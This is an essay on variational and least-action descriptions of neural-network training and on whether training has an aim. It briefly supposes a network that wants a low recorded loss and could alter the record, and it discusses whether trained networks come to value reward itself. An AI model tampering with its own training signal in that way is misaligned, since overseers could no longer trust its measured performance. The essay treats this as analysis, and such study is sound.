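| 0.135 | e^(−t), descent | −0.491 | 0.491 |
| 1 | falls to 0.648 and climbs back | 0 | 0.762 |
| 7.39 | e^t, ascent | +26.8 | 26.8 |

Pehle and Slotine write that gradient descent paths optimally balance the speed of the parameters against the size of the gradient. This is true only compared with other paths to the same endpoint, and training does not fix the endpoint in advance. If we leave the endpoint free, the path with the lowest action ends at 0.266 and has an action of 0.482, slightly less than that of descent. Restoring the dℓ/dt term, which we could ignore with fixed endpoints, solves the problem. This term distinguishes descent from ascent, and with it included, only descent makes the full square zero.

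Pehle and Slotine also prove that the energy of L, ½|θ̇|² − ½|∇ℓ|², is zero on descent and ascent paths. With several parameters, other paths have zero energy too. For ℓ = ½θ₁² + ½θ₂², the path (e^(−t), e^t) satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equations with zero energy, but it descends in one parameter and ascends in the other. It is a descent path for a different loss, ½θ₁² − ½θ₂², which has no minimum. The two losses share a Lagrangian because their gradients have the same length everywhere, and L depends on the gradient only through its length.

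### Noise gives the action a meaning

Random noise in the parameters gives meaning to the value of S on paths that training would otherwise never take. *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025), a work on the physics of small noisy systems, shows that for gradient flow with noise of equal strength in every direction, the probability of a path is proportional to e^(−βS). Here S is ∫ ¼|θ̇ + ∇ℓ|² dt, and β is large when the noise is weak. *Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling* (2025) describes this S, the Onsager–Machlup action, as the stochastic analogue of the principle of least action, because minimizing it yields the most probable path.

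For ℓ = ½θ² and β = 20, a parameter that stays near θ = 1 for one unit of time has an action of 0.25. The factor e^(−5) makes this path about 150 times less likely than one close to the descent curve. Strictly, the formula needs another term, which *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) says distinguishes a path probability from a sum of squared deviations. For a quadratic loss, that term is the same for every path.

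Since ¼|θ̇ + ∇ℓ|² equals ¼|θ̇ − ∇ℓ|² + dℓ/dt, the action of a path that raises the loss is at least the increase in loss. Only gradient ascent, θ̇ = ∇ℓ, achieves this minimum. When noise carries the parameters uphill, their most probable path is therefore a gradient-descent path in reverse.

The noise in real training comes from the random choice of examples, and it need not be equally strong in every direction. *Geometric Learning Dynamics* (Vanchurin, 2025) represents this noise by a matrix that varies with the parameters. The action would then have to weight deviations according to how noisy each direction is, so one would need to measure the noise before using the action to calculate probabilities.

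### Training with momentum

Many optimizers give the parameters momentum, so that each step also depends on earlier gradients. In continuous time, the parameters then move like a ball that rolls over the loss landscape with friction γ:

θ̈ + γθ̇ + ∇ℓ = 0.

Lee, Lee and Yi (2025), in *Bulk-boundary decomposition of neural networks*, use the Lagrangian

L = e^(γt)(½|θ̇|² − ℓ).

This is the Lagrangian of a mass on a spring with friction, with the loss as the potential energy. Gradient flow is the limit of strong friction. For ℓ = ½θ² and γ = 10, the parameter soon settles into decay at a rate of 0.101, while gradient flow with a learning rate of 1/γ gives 0.1.

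*Backpropagation as Dirac-bracket dynamics of dissipative training* (2026) states that Hamilton's principle in its usual form does not apply to optimizers, because they dissipate energy. This does not contradict the use of the growing factor e^(γt), which is not part of the usual form. The paper instead treats each layer's activity as an extra coordinate and the network's equations as constraints. These constraints yield exactly the same gradient as backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients layer by layer.

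The loss enters Lee and colleagues' Lagrangian with a minus sign, so a path can have a lower action than another despite a higher total loss. For example, with ℓ = ½θ² and γ = 1, a parameter that rests at the minimum for 4 units of time has zero total loss and zero action. Over the same time, the path θ = e^(−t/2) sin(πt/4), which leaves the minimum and returns at the end, has a total loss of 0.17 and an action of −0.13.

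The Lagrangian is not unique either. If the loss is quadratic and its directions are independent, as in ℓ = ½θ₁² + 2θ₂², we can multiply each parameter's part of the Lagrangian by its own non-zero constant without changing any path, just as we can for two independent springs. This changes the apparent loss a great deal, as two parameter settings show.

| Constant for θ₂ | Apparent loss | At (3, 0) | At (0, 1) |
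|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½θ₁² + 2θ₂² | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | ½θ₁² + 6θ₂² | 4.5 | 6 |
| −1 | ½θ₁² − 2θ₂² | 4.5 | −2 |

The better setting differs between the first and second rows. In the third row the loss has no minimum, yet training with momentum still brings both parameters to zero, because the constant also reverses the sign of the kinetic term for θ₂.

Gradient flow allows the same trade. A positive constant changes how distance is measured in that direction, and Pehle and Slotine note that a network has no unique measure of distance. The rival Lagrangians require independent directions. Near a minimum, most smooth losses are approximately quadratic, so a suitable choice of coordinates makes their directions independent. Further away, the directions usually interact, which can rule out the rival Lagrangians, as it did for the two equal springs. Equal friction in every direction does not change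 that test.

Lee and colleagues instead use their Lagrangian to derive an equation for how "energy" flows from layer to layer. They first change coordinates, replacing each neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its input, with the neuron's total input. The Lagrangian then separates into a part that depends only on the network's architecture and a part at the input and output layers that contains the training data. They derive the energy equation from this separated form.

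### Learning rules as optimal control

To get an action that does add up the loss, one has to reverse the sign. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, look for the path that minimizes

J = ∫ (|θ̇|²/2η + kℓ) e^(−γt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

The first term penalizes changing the parameters quickly, the second penalizes high loss, and the exponential gives future penalties less weight. The constants η and k set the relative size of the two penalties. Vastola and colleagues chose the plus sign so that the best path would minimize J instead of only making it stationary.

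The Euler–Lagrange equation is θ̈ = γθ̇ + ηk∇ℓ. In the equation for training with momentum, both terms on the right have minus signs. For ℓ = ½θ² with η = k = 1, the Euler–Lagrange equation has one growing and one decaying solution, and the growing one makes J infinite. With γ = 0, the Lagrangian is ½θ̇² + ½θ², the same one that gradient descent and ascent share. The term ½θ² is the loss here and half the squared gradient in the earlier case, which are equal for this ℓ.

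Vastola and colleagues say that planning over many steps produces momentum more or less automatically. That is doubtful, because the planned paths differ from those of an ordinary optimizer with momentum that starts at rest from θ = 1.

| γ | Training with momentum | Path that minimizes J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cos t, which never settles | e^(−t) |
| 1 | overshoots to −0.16 and swings back | e^(−0.62t) |
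| 10 | decays at a rate of 0.101 after a brief start | e^(−0.099t) |

On the path that minimizes J, the velocity depends only on the present value of θ, so earlier gradients affect it only through that value. The two columns agree only when γ is large, where both reduce to gradient flow.

Minimizing J exactly would require knowing the whole loss landscape in advance. In a numerical example with two valleys, the best path climbs out of the shallower valley to reach the deeper one, which gradient descent would not do. To obtain familiar rules, Vastola and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current parameters and take only the beginning of the best path. Different assumptions then lead to different rules:

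- Heavy discounting of the future gives gradient descent.
- A different measure of distance between parameter settings gives natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix that defines the distance.
- No discounting gives what they call a ballistic rule, in which a direction with four times the curvature converges twice as fast instead of four times as fast.
- A model of how the gradient and curvature drift over time gives a rule close to Adam, a popular optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The model assumes that the curvature is proportional to the variance of the gradients.

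They also consider parameters that drift by themselves with a velocity f(θ), so that only departures from the drift are penalized. If f is not the gradient of any function, the best rule is not gradient descent on any loss, with or without momentum. For example, a circular drift makes the best path spiral towards a point that is not the minimum of the loss.

These derivations show what each rule would be optimal for. But J is an assumption, and the choice of discounting, distance and drift largely determines which rule results.

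### Postulated Lagrangians

Guo and Schölkopf (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, openly postulate that learning searches for a path of stationary action. For fitting a model to data, their Lagrangian is

L = (1/2P)(∇ℓ)ᵀF⁻¹∇ℓ − ℓ.

In their notation, ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is high when the model fits well, P is the number of parameters, and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly small parameter changes affect the model's predictions. To get a learning rule, they identify the first term with the kinetic energy |θ̇|²/2P and conclude that θ̇ = F^(−1/2)∇ℓ. Adam and a related optimizer, RMSprop, approximate this rule.

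That last step does not follow from stationary action. Equating the two expressions fixes the speed of the parameters but not their direction. The opposite rule, θ̇ = −F^(−1/2)∇ℓ, has the same kinetic energy and makes the fit worse. Guo and Schölkopf also derive Bellman's equation, the basis of many methods for learning from rewards, but they say that this is textbook material.

A related argument concerns sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) treat the loss ℓ as a potential energy and define a kinetic energy ½m θ̇ᵀGθ̇, where G is the Fisher information. They add friction as a separate force proportional to the momentum mGθ̇, then let the mass m shrink to zero while the friction stays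 finite. The result is natural gradient flow, θ̇ = −G⁻¹∇ℓ, up to a constant factor.

The kinetic energy disappears in this limit, so G remains only in the friction term. If the friction were proportional to θ̇ instead, the same Lagrangian would give ordinary gradient flow. Vafaii and colleagues choose their version because it does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the model, and they acknowledge that others are possible. The reason for the natural gradient is therefore coordinate independence, which one can require without mentioning an action. They also say that simpler arguments are enough to justify the rule.

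Vanchurin postulates more broadly that entropy production is stationary, subject to a condition on how the loss changes, and assumes that learning is more fundamental than physics.

Some other work applies the principle to the path of the neurons' activity over time instead of the path of the parameters. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) makes an action stationary over a network's changing states, and *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (2026) does the same with an energy added up over time. The second paper then trains the connection strengths by ordinary gradient descent.

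### Experiments on the resulting rules

Most of these papers reformulate known rules and do not test the action itself. Lee and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work, as do Guo and Schölkopf. Guo and Schölkopf do plot the prediction errors of small language models, which fall more and more slowly over the course of a text, but many theories of learning would predict this pattern. Pehle and Slotine mention image-classification experiments but report no results.

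Vastola and colleagues tested their ballistic rule by training a small network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a small convolutional network on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). The rule generally did better than stochastic gradient descent, and either about as well as Adam or worse. Because the curvature takes a lot of computation, they replaced it with a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, so each step is the gradient divided by the square root of that average. This is RMSprop, which dates from 2012, so the results are little evidence for or against the new derivation.

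Vafaii and colleagues report the most extensive tests. They trained their sparse autoencoder, BeFOND, on the internal activity of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 50 million tokens (word fragments) of text. With a dictionary of 524,288 features, they averaged results over three training runs for BeFOND and five for each of the other methods they trained.

| Test | BeFOND | Best standard autoencoder trained on the same amount of text |
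|---|---|---|
| Changing one attribute without disturbing others | 0.827 | 0.748 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature, average accuracy over 113 tasks | 0.789 | 0.774 |

BeFOND also differs from its competitors in how it decides which features are present, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the natural gradient. Vafaii and colleagues ran a better test on synthetic data with known features. BeFOND recovered those features more accurately and with fewer updates than separately tuned versions that used ordinary gradients.

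Vafaii and colleagues also give a proof that explains the natural gradient's advantage. If the most common feature is active 50 times as often as the rarest, ordinary gradient flow takes at least 50 times as long to correct errors in its slowest direction as in its fastest. Under simplifying assumptions, natural gradient flow corrects errors in all directions at the same rate. The proof does not use an action, and the experiments support the natural gradient however one derives it. Vafaii and colleagues also derive the same rule another way, by limiting how far the model's predictions may change in one step.

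## What the dispute in physics implies about training's objective

People who say that training minimizes the loss may mean any of three things:

- Engineers train networks in order to lower the loss.
- The training process itself aims at a lower loss.
- The trained network has goals of its own, which may or may not include a low loss.

Each claim could be true without the others. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar distinction for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotions, while the machine searched through chess moves. It would be a mistake to think that the engineers searched the moves or that Deep Blue wanted them to be famous.

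The dispute over least action bears mainly on whether the process has an aim. Maupertuis had to infer a creator from the laws of motion, but we already know that engineers build neural networks. A ball's flight produces nothing that corresponds to a trained network.

### Four meanings of "loss"

The word "loss" makes it easy to slip from one claim to another, because it has at least four meanings in discussions of AI.

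| Meaning | Typical statement |
|---|---|
| Numbers that a computer calculates during training | "The loss fell from 3 to 2 overnight." |
| A mathematical function | "Gradient descent converges if the loss is convex." |
| A stand-in for what people want | "This loss captures good novel-writing." |
| Something a network cares about | "The network wants a low loss." |

If an engineer reports that the loss of a novel-writing network has fallen from 3 to 2, that is a measurement. Whether the network now writes better novels depends on how well the loss reflects good writing. The claim that the network wants to write good novels is about how it works inside, which the loss does not describe. Even "wants a low loss" is ambiguous. A network might want to make accurate predictions, or it might want the computer to record a low number, and these would lead to different behaviour if the network could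 alter the record.

*Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a network's actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. It argues that trained networks will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. It also argues that reward "chisels" habits of thought into the network rather than measuring how good an outcome is. In Aristotle's terms, reward is then an efficient cause, not a final cause.

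Describing reward as a cause seems right, since the reward arrives after the action and changes the parameters. But the prediction about what networks will value does not necessarily follow from this. Training strengthens whatever led to high reward, which in some networks could include the pursuit of reward.

The path a network's parameters take during training is poor evidence about its goals in any case. Two networks that give the same answers to every training example have the same loss, but they may behave differently on other inputs. To distinguish between possible goals, researchers can put a trained network in new situations and see what it does.

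### From the path of training to an aim

Strang and colleagues write that the action "behaves like a cost function", and Vastola and colleagues compare the loss to potential energy. Neither paper draws a conclusion about purpose, so applying the old dispute to training is an argument by analogy, not an established position. The inference in question is that the parameters follow a path that optimizes some quantity, so training aims at that quantity.

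One difficulty is that such a description can be very easy to find. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that any learning rule that improves some measure of performance over a period is natural gradient descent on a suitable loss. Each update equals the negative gradient of that loss multiplied by a positive definite matrix, which always turns a direction by less than 90 degrees.

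For example, take the loss ℓ = ½θ₁² + ½θ₂² and the rule

θ̇₁ = −θ₁ − 3θ₂, θ̇₂ = 3θ₁ − θ₂.

The parameters spiral in to zero, moving three times as fast sideways as downhill. At the point (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0) and the velocity is (−1, 3). Multiplying the negative gradient by the positive definite matrix with rows (1, −3) and (−3, 10) gives this velocity. Rotated versions of the matrix do the same at other points. The rule therefore counts as natural gradient descent on ℓ, although most of the movement does not lower ℓ.

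The same spiral also lowers ½θ₁² + ¾θ₂² at every moment, so it is natural gradient descent on that loss too. The two losses rank parameters differently. The first is 0.605 at (1.1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 1), while the second is 0.605 and 0.75 at the same points. We could not discover which loss the rule was "for" by watching the spiral, just as we cannot find the ball's Lagrangian by watching its flights.

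Shoji and colleagues' result has some content, because it excludes a rule that moves the parameters around a circle forever. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* raises a similar problem about agents. For many systems, one can work backwards from the behaviour to preferences and beliefs that would make it optimal, so calling a system an optimizer predicts very little about it.

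Some systems have no Lagrangian at all. The writer Gwern suggests that neural networks may learn to reason about purposes even from physical data, because treating a river or a planet as trying to minimize something is a useful shortcut. This is a claim about what networks learn, not about what training aims at. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* (2025), which quotes the suggestion, replies that the shortcut is far from universal and gives friction and the equations of viscous fluids as counterexamples. Friction is a poor choice, since a weight on a spring with friction does have a Lagrangian. But Douglas's pair of equations has none, so the reply is right that the shortcut does not always work.

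There is also less to explain in training than there was in optics. Fermat's principle seemed to require light to know its destination, but an update in gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current parameters. Vastola and colleagues show in what sense a single update is optimal. If Δθ is the change in the parameters and η the learning rate, it minimizes

|Δθ|²/2η + ∇ℓ·Δθ,

which is a penalty for large steps plus the estimated change in the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δθ = −η∇ℓ. Nothing in this formula refers to where training will end.

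Even with this step-by-step law, we need the loss to explain every update. The rule for gradient descent contains the loss, whereas we can state that a ball accelerates at −10 m/s² without mentioning its action. But the loss explains each update only as a cause that acts at the current point.

### What the code adds

We have evidence about training besides the path of the parameters. If a computer program produced the spiral, we could read the program to see whether it calculated ½θ₂², ¾θ₂² or neither, whereas physicists trying to choose between the ball's Lagrangians have no such program to read. We could also change the loss and watch the path change.

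The sign of the loss also matters, unlike the sign of the action. Adding 1,000 to a loss doesn't affect training, and multiplying it by 7 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 7 in plain gradient descent. But reversing the sign turns descent into ascent, and it is clear which of the two an ordinary training run performs.

Even so, the quantity that training improves may not appear in the code. Because its steps have finite size, gradient descent follows a slightly modified loss. The discrepancies are larger in reinforcement learning. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) examines methods that train a language model on questions with checkable answers. Each method raises the average of some function of p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and the function depends on how the method weights correct and incorrect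 answers. REINFORCE raises the average of p itself. Rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, raises the average of something close to log p. GRPO, a popular method, raises the average of something close to arcsin √p.

All three functions increase with p, so any change that improves one of them on a single question improves the others too. Across two questions, a change can improve one function and worsen another. For example, a change in the parameters might raise the probability of success on a hard question from 1% to 2% but lower it on an easier one from 50% to 47%.

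| Method | Function | Effect on the total for both questions |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | −0.02 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | +0.63 |
| GRPO | arcsin √p | +0.012 |

The change is worse by REINFORCE's measure and better by the other two. An engineer could run any of these programs to "get more answers right" without knowing which trade-offs that program favours.

Sometimes the code fully specifies the updates, but they don't follow the gradient of any objective. Many reinforcement-learning programs discount later rewards. With a factor of 0.9 per step, for instance, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value. The theorem behind these methods also requires the program to discount the updates for later decisions, but many programs don't. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting average update need not be the gradient of any function.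 In some tasks, it drives the network towards the worst possible behaviour.

### Why people chose the loss

People choose a loss for a reason, which is good evidence that engineers use training to lower it. But a low training loss is rarely all they want. Vastola and colleagues describe the training loss as a noisy version of the test loss, the error on examples the network has not seen. Engineers often stop training when the test loss starts to rise, even though the training loss is still falling. They would have no reason to stop then if a low training loss were their final purpose.

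The engineers' purpose also does not automatically belong to the process. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people made it for that, but nobody thinks it is trying to open them. Maupertuis could likewise have held that God had a purpose in choosing the laws of motion without holding that a stone has one.

### Settling down despite disturbance

A better argument for an aim in the process itself comes from the way training behaves. Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate

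dℓ/dt = −|∇ℓ|²,

so it falls until the gradient is zero. A network can reach a low loss and stay there, whereas a stationary action belongs to a ball's whole flight.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses this difference to define an optimizing system. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any point in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to the whole physical system, including the computer as well as the numbers it adjusts.

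Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

The essay's claim that every starting number leads to the square root of 2 is wrong for the program it prints. If we overwrite x with −1, the program ends at −1.414, where the loss has a second minimum. If we overwrite it with 30, the next value is about −78 and the numbers grow in magnitude without limit, because the steps are too large for such a steep slope. The program still meets the definition, which requires only a basin that is large compared with the target.

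An undamped weight on a spring does not meet it. If the weight swings 1 metre to each side and someone pulls it out to 3 metres and releases it, it swings 3 metres to each side from then on. Flint says the same of a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. (Elsewhere the essay gives a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop, which contradicts this.)

If a state includes both position and velocity, no frictionless system whose forces depend only on position can meet the definition. On a chart of velocity against position, many copies of the weight, each starting in a different state, fill a region. Without friction, that region may change shape as the copies move, but its area stays the same, so a large region cannot shrink into a small one. With friction γ, the area shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt). If γ is 1 per second, less than 1% of the area remains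 after five seconds.

The damped weight has a Lagrangian too, so a system can have a stationary action whether or not it is an optimizing system. Under Flint's definition, the damped weight's target is rest at the centre, not a stationary action. By this standard, Maupertuis was wrong to look for nature's aims in the action.

The definition also avoids much of the trouble with rival objectives, because it depends only on where a system ends up. The two losses that fit the spiral have the same minimum, so they give the same target. But we therefore can't use the definition to determine which loss is being minimized, and that matters when training stops before reaching a minimum or when no parameters can satisfy every demand at once.

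### Whether settling down is an aim

In defining an optimizing system, Flint deliberately leaves open whether optimization requires an intention. A tree meets the definition because it grows towards its full size even after losing branches, and a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets it too. If meeting the definition were enough for having an aim, the ball would have one.

Training resembles a robot more than a ball in one respect that Flint discusses. A tiny change to a robot's memory can give it a different destination, while no tiny change will make a ball roll somewhere else. Training is just as easy to redirect as the robot, since changing one character in the code can reverse the sign of the loss. This makes training an unusually flexible tool, but the engineers redirect it.

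A review published with *The ground of optimization* objects that the paper's definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor, and that it leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition without this requirement would put runaway global warming in the same category as a dangerous AI. The requirement excludes the ball in the valley, but it does not obviously exclude training, because the same program can fit a network to speech, chess games or photographs.

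*The Road to Wanting* sets a different standard. It says that a rolling rock does not show wantlike behaviour, but that we would start to speak of wanting if the rock kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. A thermostat shows a little of this behaviour because it keeps a house within a range of temperatures under varied conditions, but it does not predict the results of its actions, search among alternatives or learn from what happens.

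Gradient descent does slightly better than a thermostat here, because the gradient estimates how any small change in the parameters would affect the loss, and the update is the best small change according to that estimate. But the estimate covers only one step. Along one parameter, the two-valley loss that Vastola and colleagues use is (θ² − 1)² − ½θ. Like the rock in the ravine, plain gradient descent starting from θ = −0.5 gets stuck in the valley at −0.93, where the loss is 0.48, although the other valley, at 1.06, has a loss of −0.51.

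It also does not check whether its estimates were right. When Flint's program starts from 30, every step increases the loss, but the program keeps going, much as a thermostat with a broken thermometer keeps the heater on however hot the house becomes. Engineers can add a check that shortens any step that raises the loss, and momentum or noise can sometimes carry the parameters out of a shallow valley. These additions make the behaviour more robust, so the question of whether training has an aim may not have a yes-or-no answer.

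One can also describe training as if it had an aim without deciding whether it does. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes this approach to agents in general. The description is useful for training because it correctly predicts that the parameters will usually recover from a small disturbance. Describing a ball in flight this way predicts nothing that Newton's law does not, and it is wrong if it leads us to expect the ball to return to its original path after a gust of wind.

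The recovery supports the thin kind of teleology that McDonough finds in Leibniz, which requires only that behaviour adjust to circumstances. But the recovery gives no reason to think that a low loss is good for the training process, or that anything in the process prefers it.
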